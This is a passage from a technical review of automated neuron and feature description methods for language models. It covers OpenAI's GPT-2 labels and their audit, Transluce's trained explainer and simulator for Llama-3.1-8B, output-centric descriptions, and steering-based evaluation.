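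Some concepts also had few labels to choose from. Only 0.3% of labels are about time expressions. If they are spread evenly, that's about 19 neurons per layer, but even the smallest group in the test has 64. Most neurons in the group would then have labels unrelated to time, so it would be strange if the group did much better than a random one. For plurals, there would be about six relevant neurons per layer. Numbers, the one concept where the labels beat chance, also has the most labels. However, 9% of labels are about verbs, which is plenty to fill the smaller groups, and those labels did no better than chance. The shortage of labels therefore probably explains some of the poor results but not all.

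### Bad labels and weak neurons

Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer. This finding is separate from the failure of the labels, since a single neuron would have failed the swapping test even with a perfect label.

Suppose that 200 neurons all help encode the year 2023. If you change one of them to its value for 2000, the other 199 still indicate 2023, and the model answers 2024. All 200 neurons could be correctly labeled "years", and the test would still fail because each one has so little influence. This fits later work in which making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons.

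The evidence against the labels comes from comparing groups of the same size. If 64 neurons chosen by measured activations have a clear effect and 64 chosen by label don't, group size can't explain the difference.

Swapping a whole layer did change the answers, especially in the first layer. In the middle and later layers, the researchers had to swap neurons in several consecutive layers to see an effect. They conclude that individual neurons are probably the wrong unit for studying cause and effect. Researchers now often apply the same test to combinations of neurons. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies how a Llama model reasons about cyclic concepts, uses a method called distributed alignment search. This method trains a program to find a small set of directions in the model's internal state for which interchange interventions give the expected answers.

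The swaps alone don't support that conclusion, because a neuron could have one clear meaning and a small, consistent effect that doesn't change the model's top answer. The test records only that answer, so it would have missed a small shift in the probabilities of 2024 and 2001.

### What a failed swap can and can't rule out

Huang and colleagues accept that a neuron may fail because they chose the wrong task. They argue that one task where a swap works is strong evidence for a label, and that each failure makes the label a little less credible without refuting it. They used two tasks per concept, which leaves others untested. A neuron labelled "numbers" could help the model continue a numbered list or format a price, and the tests on converting miles and comparing years would not reveal that.

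The researchers raise a version of this problem themselves. Two neurons can share the label "numerical values" even though one, in an early layer, detects a number and the other, in a later layer, compares two numbers. They tried to account for this by varying the kind of task and where in the prompt they made the swap.

A more basic limitation is that the test checks for an effect only where the label implies one. EleutherAI found a feature in Pythia, a family of small research models, that activates on prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation marks. The tokens it promotes most are "her", "she" and other female pronouns. A label based on its inputs would be something like "function words". If GPT-2 XL has a neuron like this, it could be important for choosing between "he" and "she", but the audit would not have put it in the group for people's names. It would count as a missed neuron on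 the pronoun task and, if someone tested it on a task about prepositions, as a failure there too.

EleutherAI cites the audit as a reason to score such features by their effects. Its later paper, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced a score based on intervening on a feature and found that this score can explain some features that activation-based scores miss. Steering later gave researchers another way to test for effects without first guessing the right task.

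OpenAI could also object that it never said its labels describe what neurons do. Bills and colleagues had warned that the labels cover only how a neuron responds to text, not its downstream effects. By that standard, only the test of what activates the neurons tests OpenAI's claims, and the swaps test what readers are likely to infer. That inference is common enough to be worth testing, because someone who sees a neuron labelled "locations" will likely expect the model to use it for tasks that involve places.

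The results also come from a single model that was already old in 2023, and Huang and colleagues say the findings shouldn't be applied directly to newer architectures. Newer explainers may also write better labels, but better labels wouldn't increase a single neuron's influence.

### The case against explaining neurons in sentences

The audit ends with the more general criticism that ordinary language is too vague for explaining neurons. Huang and colleagues ran into this problem when deciding which strings fit each label. For example, "years between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include 2000 and 2003, and they assumed that it does.

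Many of GPT-4's labels name a broad category and then a narrower one. The label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether the neuron should activate on a question mark, and "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s" leaves it unclear whether it should activate on 1995. The phrase "related to" appears in more than 30% of the labels (over 92,000). One label, "mentions of pizza and related food items", could include lasagne, mozzarella, both or neither.

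Nobody can clarify a vague label that GPT-4 wrote in 2023 by asking the model, because a new conversation with it would only produce another interpretation. Vagueness is rarely a problem between people. If a colleague told you that a neuron responds to food related to pizza, you could ask whether that includes lasagne.

Vagueness also makes a label harder to refute. If a neuron labelled "pizza and related food items" activates on "oven", a generous reader could count that as a success. Atkinson and Feucht note that many of the highest-scoring explanations are extremely vague. Vague labels also cast some doubt on the audit's own numbers. If a neuron responds only to periods and GPT-3.5 included question marks in its list of strings, precision would fall because of how GPT-3.5 read the label. The researchers removed ambiguous sentences, which should have limited this effect, but a different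 reading of 300 labels would probably have given a somewhat different F1.

Huang and colleagues consider asking the explainer to write in a restricted English with fixed rules. They object that readers would need training to understand the labels, which removes much of the appeal of using English. They would prefer an existing formal language, such as a programming language, whose meaning is already exact.

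Partly in response to this criticism, Boggust and colleagues introduced semantic regexes, which are a compromise between the two. For a feature that activates on "54", one sentence-based method produced the explanation that it responds to the sequence 54 "indicating a year, time, or numeric reference frequently associated with events". The semantic regex for the same feature specifies only the exact string "54". Across the features they tested, the median semantic regex was 41 characters long, compared with 139 for explanations from that method and 55 for those from a method based on OpenAI's prompt.

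The structured descriptions scored better on clarity, which penalises overly broad labels, than those from OpenAI's prompt. But they were no more accurate overall than ordinary sentences, so vague wording is probably a smaller problem than choosing the wrong trigger. For example, "days of the week" is already a precise label, and a formal version of it would still have left out "on Facebook".

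## Transluce's trained neuron describers

In October 2024, Transluce, an independent AI research lab, released descriptions of all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) kept OpenAI's pairing of explainer and simulator, but trained smaller models for both jobs and had the explainer generate 25 candidates for each description. They cite the Stanford audit's finding that automated descriptions are often imprecise, and they wanted to produce better ones cheaply enough to label a whole model.

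### More text and two descriptions per neuron

OpenAI looked for each neuron's top passages in three or four million tokens of GPT-2's training data. Choi and colleagues searched a million conversations with chatbots and a ten-billion-token sample of web text, a much larger and more varied collection. The conversations matter because the subject model is a chatbot, and a neuron for requests to debug code, for example, might have few good examples in ordinary web pages. The researchers also put the standard opening of a Llama chat before each web excerpt so that the model would process it as a user's message.

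Transluce divided the collection into three equal parts. The explainer saw passages from one part, the simulator used another to choose between descriptions, and the third was kept for final checks. With 25 attempts, one description might score too high on the selection passages by luck. On 100 random neurons, however, scores on the selection and final-check passages differed by only 0.04 on average.

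Llama's neurons also need different treatment from GPT-2's because their activations can be strongly negative. With $k_i$ and $k'_i$ for the neuron's two reading vectors, the activation is:

$$a_i(x) = \text{SiLU}(k_i \cdot x)\,(k'_i \cdot x)$$

SiLU is a smooth approximation of ReLU that never goes far below zero, so the second factor usually determines the activation's sign. If the first factor is 2, a second factor of 3 gives an activation of 6, and −3 gives −6.

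Choi and colleagues collect each neuron's most positive and most negative passages separately and write a description for each set, or 917,504 descriptions in total. One neuron's most positive passages mention the East Coast and the eastern Sierra, while its most negative ones mention Portland, Puget Sound and a town in Washington State. A method that recorded only positive activations would have missed the second group. Two descriptions may be too few for some neurons, because a positive activation can come from multiplying two positive factors or two negative ones, and Gerstner and Schütze report that the four possible combinations of signs sometimes have quite different functions.

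### Choosing the best of many descriptions

The explainer's prompt contains 10 to 20 passages, compared with five in OpenAI's, and puts double curly brackets around the tokens that activate the neuron most. This is close to the Highlight format that Lee and colleagues had tested. Each prompt is about 2,200 tokens long, slightly shorter than OpenAI's, which held far less text. The brackets also led to better descriptions than OpenAI's format.

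The biggest improvement came from asking for many descriptions and keeping the one with the highest simulation score. Transluce's example is neuron 8883 in the last layer. Its top positive passages include a legal notice with the word "OBTAIN", a software bug report marked "NOTABUG", an Italian sentence with "stabilito" and a Russian one with "наборов". The explainer produced five descriptions, paraphrased here:

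| Description | Simulation score |
|---|---|
| Terms from technical information or official documents | 0.01 |
| Technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| Stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| Certain capital letters, especially A and B | 0.28 |
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "НАБ" | 0.86 |

The neuron responds to the letters "ab", even in Cyrillic. If the explainer had made only one attempt, it could easily have produced one of the other four descriptions, and the neuron would have looked impossible to explain. Some of the low scores in OpenAI's data may have come from similar bad luck.

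Sampling several descriptions helps only if they differ, so Choi and colleagues varied the number of passages and the worked example in the prompt. Scores fell when the prompt included more than one worked example or asked the explainer to reason step by step. They suspect that both changes made the descriptions too similar, but note that this can't explain why extra examples lowered scores even when the explainer made only one attempt.

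The gains from sampling more descriptions shrink quickly, following a power law, so the researchers also trained the explainer to write better ones. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write 50 descriptions for each sign of 2,000 neurons, then fine-tuned it on the best ones. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini would need about 150 attempts to match what the fine-tuned model achieves with 50. Each published description is the best of 25 from the fine-tuned model.

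Choi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct itself as another explainer, using descriptions of 8,000 neurons. It scored slightly higher than the trained GPT-4o-mini. Other researchers can therefore describe neurons with a fairly small open model instead of paying for access to a proprietary one.

### Training the simulator

Making 25 attempts at each of 917,504 descriptions produces about 23 million candidates, each of which needs testing on 25 passages. OpenAI's simulation method was too slow for this because it uses a large model and a long prompt.

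Choi and colleagues instead fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a simulator that reads a description and some plain text and outputs a number from 0 to 10 at each token. The simulator needed accurate descriptions to learn how descriptions relate to activations, but the researchers needed a simulator to find out which descriptions were accurate.

Transluce first trained a simulator on randomly chosen descriptions, good and bad, of about 2,100 neurons. It then used that simulator to pick the best descriptions of 2,000 more neurons, and trained a second simulator on those. Transluce used this second simulator to choose the descriptions it published.

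The simulator couldn't at first handle neurons that respond to the special tokens marking the structure of a chat, such as the end of a message. If a description mentioned one of these tokens, the simulator received the token itself instead of its name. The researchers added four stand-in tokens to its vocabulary to fix this.

Each description gets a top-and-random score like OpenAI's, but with a larger share of top passages: 20 held-out ones and five random ones.

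### Scores and cost

Choi and colleagues compared their explainer's descriptions of 100 random neurons with descriptions written by a human expert, who was also a coauthor. The expert saw the same kind of evidence as the explainer and could check scores and revise, averaging three attempts per neuron. The researchers scored both sets of descriptions with their own simulator and with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a larger model that they prompted using OpenAI's method but didn't fine-tune.

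| Simulator | Automated | Human | Neurons where the automated description won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, 8B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Prompted, 70B | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The automated descriptions scored higher than the expert's with both simulators, and both differences were statistically significant. But the explainer had 25 attempts per neuron, while the expert had about three and took more care over each, so the result doesn't show that the explainer is better than the expert at interpreting neurons.

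The choice of simulator affected scores far more than whether a person or a model wrote the descriptions. The same descriptions scored 0.61 with the trained simulator and 0.38 with the other. The trained simulator may be better at the task, but Choi and colleagues warn that it could also have learned links between wording and activations that make no sense to a person, in which case it might give higher scores to descriptions that are less useful to human readers. Scores for the human descriptions rose nearly as much with the trained simulator, which suggests that the automated descriptions' scores didn't rise just because of quirks in their wording.

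Scores of 0.61 and 0.38 are much higher than the averages of about 0.15 for GPT-2 XL, but the comparison is loose because the subject model, the text and the mix of passages all changed. Scores fell in later layers of GPT-2 XL, whereas in Llama they fall until about layer 11 and then rise. The Llama pattern appeared with three different explainers, so it probably reflects something about the neurons or the test.

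The project cost about $21,000, or $0.046 per neuron, for both signs of each neuron. Writing the descriptions cost $15,951 and simulating them cost $5,174. The breakdown doesn't include collecting the passages or training the models. The expert took 3.6 minutes per neuron for only one sign.

### A tool for finding and changing neurons

Transluce used the descriptions to build what it calls an observability interface. You type in a prompt, and the tool shows which of Llama's neurons are active, along with their descriptions. You can then strengthen or suppress groups of neurons and see how the answer changes.

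The interface can also rank neurons by attribution, an estimate of how much each one contributed to a chosen part of the output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later Transluce paper on tracing circuits, estimates attribution by multiplying a neuron's activation by the rate at which the output score changes with that activation. For example, a neuron with an activation of 5 and a rate of 0.01 has an attribution of 0.05, while one with an activation of 0.5 and a rate of 0.4 has an attribution of 0.2. The second neuron ranks higher even though its activation is ten times smaller.

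Hundreds of neurons may be relevant to a prompt, so the tool groups them. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), an outside study that used the tool to examine how Llama handles ethical questions, describes the procedure. GPT-4o-mini shortens the descriptions, another model turns them into vectors, and a program clusters the similar ones. The study notes that each cluster's title is also generated but, unlike the descriptions, is never tested against any neuron's activations.

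In a comment on Transluce's founding announcement on LessWrong, a user described using the tool to correct a mistake by Llama, which had answered "zero" when asked how many Rs are in "berry". The interface showed clusters of neurons about currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is also an abbreviation for rupees. When the user suppressed those neurons, Llama correctly answered "two".

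The descriptions were useful here, since nobody would have found the rupee neurons by looking through 458,752 numbers. It's less clear why the fix worked. The neurons may have made the model treat "rs" as money, which interfered with counting letters, or any disturbance of that size might have changed the answer from zero. Suppressing equally active neurons with unrelated labels, and asking about "carrot" and "mirror", could help show which explanation is right. Even if it's the rupee explanation, it came from the user's experiment, since the label "currency" doesn't imply that an active neuron will make the model miscount letters.

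Choi and colleagues report that some "bible" neurons found in experiments with the interface were active on text with no connection to the Bible, which makes the label seem doubtful. They suggest that superposition might be the cause, in which case seeing such neurons could help explain the model's mistakes. The label could also be too narrow, like the "days of the week" label for the neuron that also activates on "on Facebook".

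Clustering neurons by description can also group neurons that have different effects on the output, and suppressing them together may cancel some of these effects out. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report often finding units that depended on similar input but pushed the output in opposite directions. They designed the clustering in *ADAG*, their system for describing groups of neurons, to keep such units apart.

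### What selecting by simulation score leaves out

The selection process favors descriptions that fit a neuron's strongest activations, which make up most of the scored text. The five random passages will rarely reveal that a label is slightly too broad, as the audit found with OpenAI's scores. Choi and colleagues learned from early use of their interface that steering needs more precise descriptions that also exclude related contexts where the neuron is inactive.

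They also noticed that neurons with high attribution to an output often have activations below the range that their descriptions cover. In the attribution example above, the second neuron mattered at an activation of 0.5. If its top passages reach 6, its label describes those passages and may be unrelated to the prompt on the screen.

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) found some evidence that Transluce's descriptions do worse on weaker activations. For 150 neurons, a language model judged whether Transluce's description or one based mainly on the neuron's weights better explained why a passage activated the neuron. The weight-based descriptions won 63% to 69% of the comparisons on passages ranked between 100th and 500th by activation, and their lead was smaller on the top 100. However, the test uses only passages that activate the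 neuron, so it could favour a description that lists more things.

Describing the full range of a neuron's activations still wouldn't explain what it does to the output. The explainer isn't given the neuron's output vector, and the simulator predicts only activations. Selection may even work against descriptions that mention effects. Suppose the candidates for the capital-letter neuron from earlier were "periods" and "periods, making the next word start with a capital". The second is more informative, but it could lead the simulator to predict activations on capitalised words, where the neuron is inactive, and so get a lower score. Since the explainer is trained on the winning descriptions, it would then learn to write ones like "periods".

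Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their pipeline describes what neurons represent, not how the model uses them, and suggest that other methods could use the descriptions to study cause and effect. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested Transluce's descriptions on both inputs and outputs in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. The descriptions passed about 90% of the time on inputs but only 39% on outputs, where guessing would give 33%.

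Transluce's later work puts more emphasis on outputs. In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues reuse the 2024 explainer and simulator to describe which input tokens a group of neurons depends on, but use Claude Haiku 4.5 to describe which output tokens the group makes more or less likely. They score the two descriptions separately. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) changes the training goal. It trains an assistant to predict the subject model's behaviour from its internal activations, so the assistant succeeds only if it finds information relevant to that behaviour.

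## Describing a neuron by its effect on the output

OpenAI and Transluce both started from text that activates a neuron. Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead found which tokens a neuron makes more or less likely and had a language model describe those tokens. They also devised two tests, one for the neuron's input and one for its output, to compare their descriptions with the usual kind. The group includes Mor Geva, who had earlier measured how often neurons promote the token that follows the passages that activate them most, and Atticus Geiger, who worked on the Stanford audit.

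### Finding the tokens a neuron promotes

The simpler of their two methods, vocabulary projection, needs no text at all. It treats the neuron's output vector $v_i$ as if it were the model's final internal state and converts it into a score for every token:

$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v_i)$$

LayerNorm rescales the model's internal state just before the model predicts a token, and the matrix $W_U$ turns that state into token scores. In a toy example without the rescaling, a neuron has the output vector $(0, 0.5, 0)$ and the vocabulary has three tokens. If the rows of $W_U$ are $(1, 4, 0)$ for "war", $(1, -2, 0)$ for "peace" and $(3, 0, 1)$ for "the", the scores are 2, −1 and 0. The neuron promotes "war", suppresses "peace" and does not change the score of "the".

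In a real model, GPT-4o-mini receives the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest, and writes a description of their common theme. For SAE features, Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose this version of the projection over several alternatives because its descriptions best predicted what activates a feature. That is an odd criterion for a method meant to describe a feature's effect on the output, and a different version might have described that effect better.

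Projection leaves out whatever later layers do with the neuron's contribution. The other method, token change, includes it. The researchers run the model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens each, then run it again with the neuron forced to a high activation $m$, and average the change in each token's score:

$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,\,p}\big[\ell_t(x, p;\, a_i = m) - \ell_t(x, p)\big]$$

Here $\ell_t(x, p)$ is the score of token $t$ at position $p$ of passage $x$, and $N$ is the number of positions, 1,024 in this case. If forcing the activation raises the score of "war" by 3 at half the positions and by 1 at the rest, the average change is 2. The explainer gets the 20 tokens whose scores rose most on average and the 20 whose scores fell most.

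Gur-Arieh and colleagues say that projection and token change take far less computation than collecting top-activating examples. They estimate that describing every neuron in Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, takes $3.9 \times 10^{16}$ arithmetic operations with top examples, $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ with projection and $9.9 \times 10^{13}$ with token change. The estimate for token change looks far too low. The top examples come from 3.2 million tokens of text, so the estimate for that method implies about 12 billion operations per token. At that rate, $9.9 \times 10^{13}$ operations would process about 8,000 tokens, enough to apply token change to eight of the model's roughly 240,000 neurons.

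One pass over a text collection records the activations of every neuron, while token change needs a separate run for each neuron. Token change takes very little compute for a handful of neurons. For a whole model, it would take dozens of times more compute than finding top examples in a collection of that size, though less than a search through ten billion tokens like Transluce's. Projection takes little compute in either case.

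### Putting a trigger and an effect together

The paper's main example is a feature that activates on sentences about competition in business and finance. A label based on those sentences might be "business competition". Amplifying the feature makes words about war more likely, so a label based on its outputs might be "war". Either label alone would be misleading. Someone given only "business competition" would expect amplifying the feature to produce more text about business, and someone given only "war" would expect the feature to activate on a history of the Battle of the Somme.

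Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that the feature promotes the idea of war in business and social settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war". Suppose the model has read "After months of price cuts, the two airlines are in a full-blown fare". You would need the input label to predict that the feature activates because the text is about competing companies, and the output label to predict that it raises the score of "war" as the next word.

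A blog post about *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* gives another example, an SAE feature in Gemma-2 2B. The words that activate it most include "election", "inauguration" and "funeral", and the tokens it promotes include "day", "week" and "year". The feature seems to help the model complete phrases such as "election year" and "inauguration day". The description based on its top-activating examples was "references to political events and milestones", which leaves out time and doesn't fit funerals very well.

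The researchers tried two ways of covering both what triggers a neuron and what it does once triggered in one description. They put the top examples and the promoted tokens into a single prompt requesting both, and they also joined the separate descriptions end to end. Having a model merge the descriptions into a smoother summary gave worse results.

### A test for each side

For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro uses a description to write five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that shouldn't. The researchers run all ten through the subject model and record the neuron's highest activation in each. The description passes if the average is higher for the first five than for the other five.

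This test is much more lenient than the Stanford audit. Gemini is instructed to make the inactive sentences completely unrelated to the description, so a label that is far too broad can still pass. A label like "days of the week" would probably pass too, even though its neuron also activates on "on Facebook". And because a neuron's activation usually differs at least slightly between any two sets of sentences, a completely wrong description should pass about half the time.

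In the output test, the researchers hold the neuron at a fixed activation while the subject model continues three short openings, such as "I think" and "We". They use four activations, two positive and two negative, which gives 12 short texts. They do the same with two other neurons picked at random. A language model then reads the description and the three sets of texts, and tries to pick the set that came from the described neuron. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

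One of the sets comes from a feature described as "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions". When the feature's activation was increased, the model wrote about a restaurant with an epidemic of flies and a barn with an invasion of worms, and when it was decreased, the model wrote about films, prices and software. The judge's task is easy when the texts are this distinctive.

A neuron pushed much harder than the others would also be easy to spot, so the researchers adjust the activations until each neuron changes the model's predictions by the same amount. They measure the change with the KL-divergence, which is zero when the steered and normal next-token probabilities are identical, and aim for values of 0.25 and 0.5. A value of 0.5 is a big change for one neuron to make, equal, for example, to raising one token's probability from 1% to about 22% and shrinking all the others in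 proportion.

To check the judge, three graduate students did the same task for 100 features. The judge did better, perhaps because it is hard for people to notice a theme spread thinly over a dozen fragments.

### Results for Llama's neurons

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested 80 neurons from each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 2,560 in total. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed each test. The output scores have a margin of error of about 1.9 points.

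| Source of the description | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 85.6 | 36.9 |
| Transluce's published descriptions | 89.8 | 39.0 |
| Vocabulary projection | 71.2 | 45.8 |
| Token change | 74.0 | 43.8 |
| All three kinds of evidence in one prompt | 86.2 | 41.8 |
| Three separate descriptions, joined | 84.9 | 44.6 |
| Guessing | about 50 | 33.3 |

Transluce chose its descriptions by how well they predict activations, and these descriptions have the highest input score. Their output score is only two points higher than that of ordinary descriptions based on top-activating examples, and the difference could be due to chance. A better description of what activates a neuron seems to add very little information about its effects.

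Projection and token change do better on outputs, but not well. If the judge recognises the right texts for a share $q$ of the neurons and guesses for the rest, the expected score is

$$q + \frac{1 - q}{3}$$

$q$ is about 0.19 for projection's 45.8% and about 0.09 for Transluce's 39%. By this estimate, the judge had to guess for about four out of five neurons, even with the best descriptions.

Bad descriptions may not fully explain the low scores, because even a perfect description will fail if forcing a neuron's activation produces no recognisable theme. The researchers suggest that MLP layers change the residual stream only gradually, which would make any one part of a layer hard to steer with. In the Stanford audit's interchange interventions, swapping a single neuron's activation never changed the model's answer, which fits this explanation. The scores alone don't show whether a description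 is bad or the neuron has nothing distinctive to describe.

Joining the separate descriptions looks like the best choice for someone who wants one description of each neuron. The joined description scores a few points lower than Transluce's descriptions on inputs and about one point lower than projection on outputs, though that one-point difference is within the margin of error.

### Results for SAE features

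Combining methods helped more with SAE features. For features in Gemma-2 2B's residual stream, descriptions from top examples scored 56.6 on the input test and 49.2 on the output test, while those from projection scored 50.1 and 56.5. Descriptions from one prompt containing all the evidence scored 66.6 and 64.9, better than any single method on either test.

These input scores aren't comparable to the much better ones for neurons. An SAE feature's activation is exactly zero on most text, so a wrong description usually produces a tie between the two sets of sentences, which counts as a failure, whereas a wrong description of a neuron passes about half the time.

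According to the paper, descriptions from top examples do worse on the output test than those from output-based methods for all models and feature types, but its results include exceptions. For the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, descriptions from top examples scored 71.8, about the same as token change (72.0) and well above projection (64.2). So what activates a feature can be a fairly good guide to its effects, at least for some SAEs.

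To see how the two kinds of description relate, the researchers compared them by hand for 100 SAE features from Gemma-2 2B:

| Relation | Share | From top examples | From projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Genres of storytelling, such as horror and fantasy | Genres of storytelling, especially horror and suspense |
| Composition | 23% | Political events and milestones | Days, weeks, months |
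| Abstraction | 23% | Bird species and wildlife activities | Birdwatching and ornithology |
| Different | 13% | Notable locations, organizations or events | Self-reflection, purpose and generalization |

"Composition" means that the descriptions cover different aspects of the feature and make more sense together, as with "election year". "Abstraction" means that the promoted tokens express a broader version of the idea in the activating text.

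A label based on activating text would give you a reasonable idea of the output for the 64% of features in the first and third groups, but not for the other 36%. The real share of mismatches could be higher, because the researchers looked only at descriptions that passed both tests. But the explainer may have caused some of the mismatches. For the feature in the last row, token change led to a description about the word "general", so "self-reflection" might be GPT-4o-mini's attempt to find a theme in a noisy list of tokens.

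Human ratings mostly agreed with the automated tests. Six graduate students rated descriptions of 100 SAE features. They preferred descriptions based on top examples for inputs, those based on projection for outputs, and the combined descriptions for both. They rated projection slightly lower on outputs than expected from its automated scores.

### Reviving features that seemed inactive

Some SAE features, called dead features, never activate on any text in the collection, so they have no top examples to describe. They make up as many as 29% of the features in some of Gemma-2's SAEs. A feature may be dead because it is useless or because the collection doesn't contain text that would activate it.

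Projection and token change still work on dead features, and the tokens they find can suggest inputs to try. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 dead features from Gemma-2 2B. For each one, they had Gemini write 150 sentences based on the output-side descriptions, and they made about 1,450 more prompts by stringing together the promoted and suppressed tokens. For 62% of the residual stream features and 9% of those from MLP layers, at least one prompt activated the feature.

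One revived feature, in layer 23, had a projection full of words about games and players. A line about "Player Agency" and branching narratives activated it. When the researchers amplified the feature, the model wrote about balancing a game, playing FIFA 22 and going bowling. The projection had helped them find an input that activated the feature and correctly predict its effect on the output.

Most of the revivals are less impressive, because in 73% of them the successful prompt was a single token after the marker that starts every text, which is unusual input. Any activation counted as a success, and with about 1,600 attempts per feature, some successes may have been luck. Trying the same number of random tokens would show how much the output-side descriptions helped. Still, the experiment is good evidence that some features seem "dead" only because nobody had tried the right text.

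### Whether clear triggers go with clear effects

In 2024, EleutherAI's *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced a way to score descriptions of features by the features' effects on the output. For example, one feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B has a simple effect, which is to make the model write words about reputation, but no simple description in terms of inputs. It activates wherever such a word is likely to come next, which can happen in many kinds of sentences. An exact description of those inputs would have to reproduce much of the computation the model uses to predict the word.

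The paper's intervention score uses two continuations of each prompt, one normal and one with the feature's activation increased. A separate model then reads both, and the score is how much more probable it finds the description after the steered text. With $z$ for the description and $x$ for the prompt, this is

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\log p(z \mid \text{steered}(x)) - \log p(z \mid \text{normal}(x))\big]$$

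If the model gives "reputation" a probability of 2% after the steered text and 0.2% after the normal text, that prompt contributes log 10, or about 2.3, to the score. EleutherAI also holds the KL-divergence constant, because strong enough steering could make any feature's effect obvious.

EleutherAI's prompts are real passages that stop at the first token that activates the feature. For the feature that promotes "war", they might stop just after "trade" or "bidding". Steering therefore strengthens an effect where it would naturally occur. This seems better than starting from "I think", which may have nothing to do with the feature.

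For the features in layer 32, the researchers found a slight negative correlation between intervention scores and scores for input-based descriptions. Features whose triggers were hard to describe tended to have effects that were a little easier to describe. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite this as a negative correlation between input-based scores and an intervention-based one, which is true but easy to misread because the two scores are for different descriptions of each feature. The result does not show that a good description of a feature's triggers is a bad description of its effects. There was little correlation in the early layers, where steering rarely had a describable effect, or in the last layer, for reasons that are unclear.

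In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found a sharper division between what activates a feature and how it affects the output. They scored each feature in two ways, using the 20 tokens that rank highest in its projection. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are on this list. The output score is roughly how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of the best-placed token on the list. A feature that scores high on both responds to the same tokens it makes the model write.

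Such features were rare in Gemma-2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, input scores tended to be close to zero and output scores high. In the layers between, both were low. A feature can have a clear trigger and still get a low input score. For example, the one that activates on "election" and promotes "year" would score about zero. The rarity of these features is compatible with the 41% of similar pairs in the hand comparison, because two lists can share a theme without sharing tokens.

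Arad and colleagues give the example of a feature in layer 8 that activates on "primary". Its projection also consists of versions of "primary", so a label based on its activations would agree with one based on its projection. But when they steered with the feature, the model mostly wrote other words. At moderate strength the text mentioned a teacher, and at high strength the model repeated "school", with only an occasional "primary". The feature appears to encode the current word for later layers to use in predicting what comes next. By contrast, steering with a feature in layer 22 that had "hair" in its projection made the model write about a girl whose hair was a mess.

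The distinction helps in choosing features to steer with. On the AxBench benchmark, dropping features with low output scores raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B, but only from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. The paper's abstract reports a larger "2–3x" improvement, partly because its AxBench comparison uses another team's lower scores for unfiltered features.

Better explainers haven't closed the gap between input and output scores. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao et al., 2026) applied Gur-Arieh and colleagues' two tests to descriptions of SAE features in six layers, two from each of three models. Descriptions that GPT-5 wrote from activating text scored an average of 13 points higher on inputs than GPT-4o-mini's, but only 3 points higher on outputs. In one layer of Gemma-2 27B, GPT-4o-mini's descriptions scored 33 on outputs, the same as guessing.

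He and colleagues also trained an explainer that takes the feature's output vector as input instead of text. It averaged 67 on outputs, compared with 62.5 for GPT-5. They rewarded it for descriptions that lead to activating text, not for describing outputs, so the improvement may come from access to the vector.

### Effects these methods miss

*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey of the field, calls tests of a description's effect on the output the most rigorous kind. These tests measure what input-based tests leave out, but not very precisely. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe their own output test as fairly noisy, and their methods are sensitive to the wording of the explainer's prompt. The methods also don't distinguish between promoting a concept and suppressing it, so a neuron that makes "war" less likely could be labeled "war".

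Projection is also weakest in the early layers. For the "primary" feature there, it produced a list of tokens that was easy to label but poorly predicted what the model would write. A clear theme in the projection is therefore not enough reason to trust it, especially far from the output. Token change should handle such cases better because it also runs the later layers.

Both methods assume that a neuron's effect shows up as a preference for certain tokens. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the methods may work poorly for features that are hard to put into words, such as ones that track position in the text. In *Beyond Activation Patterns*, Liu and Deng (2026) found that about a quarter of the SAE features they studied in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 directly predict output tokens. If neurons are similar, a projection won't capture the effects of most neurons well.

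Both methods would probably fail on the sentence-counting neuron from earlier. Its projection might be noise, and none of the 32 random passages used in token change is likely to contain a request for a set number of sentences, so the average change would be close to zero for every token. The explainer would still get a list of the 20 tokens that rose most and would probably find some theme in it.

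Steering often pushes neurons well outside their normal range. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues raised the KL-divergence to 1, the scores stayed about the same but the text became incoherent. For example, a feature for buying things made the model repeat "purchase" over and over. Steering to negative activations is also a problem for SAE features. Unlike Llama's neurons, they can't go below zero, so half of the text that the judge reads about an SAE feature comes from a state that the model never enters on its own.

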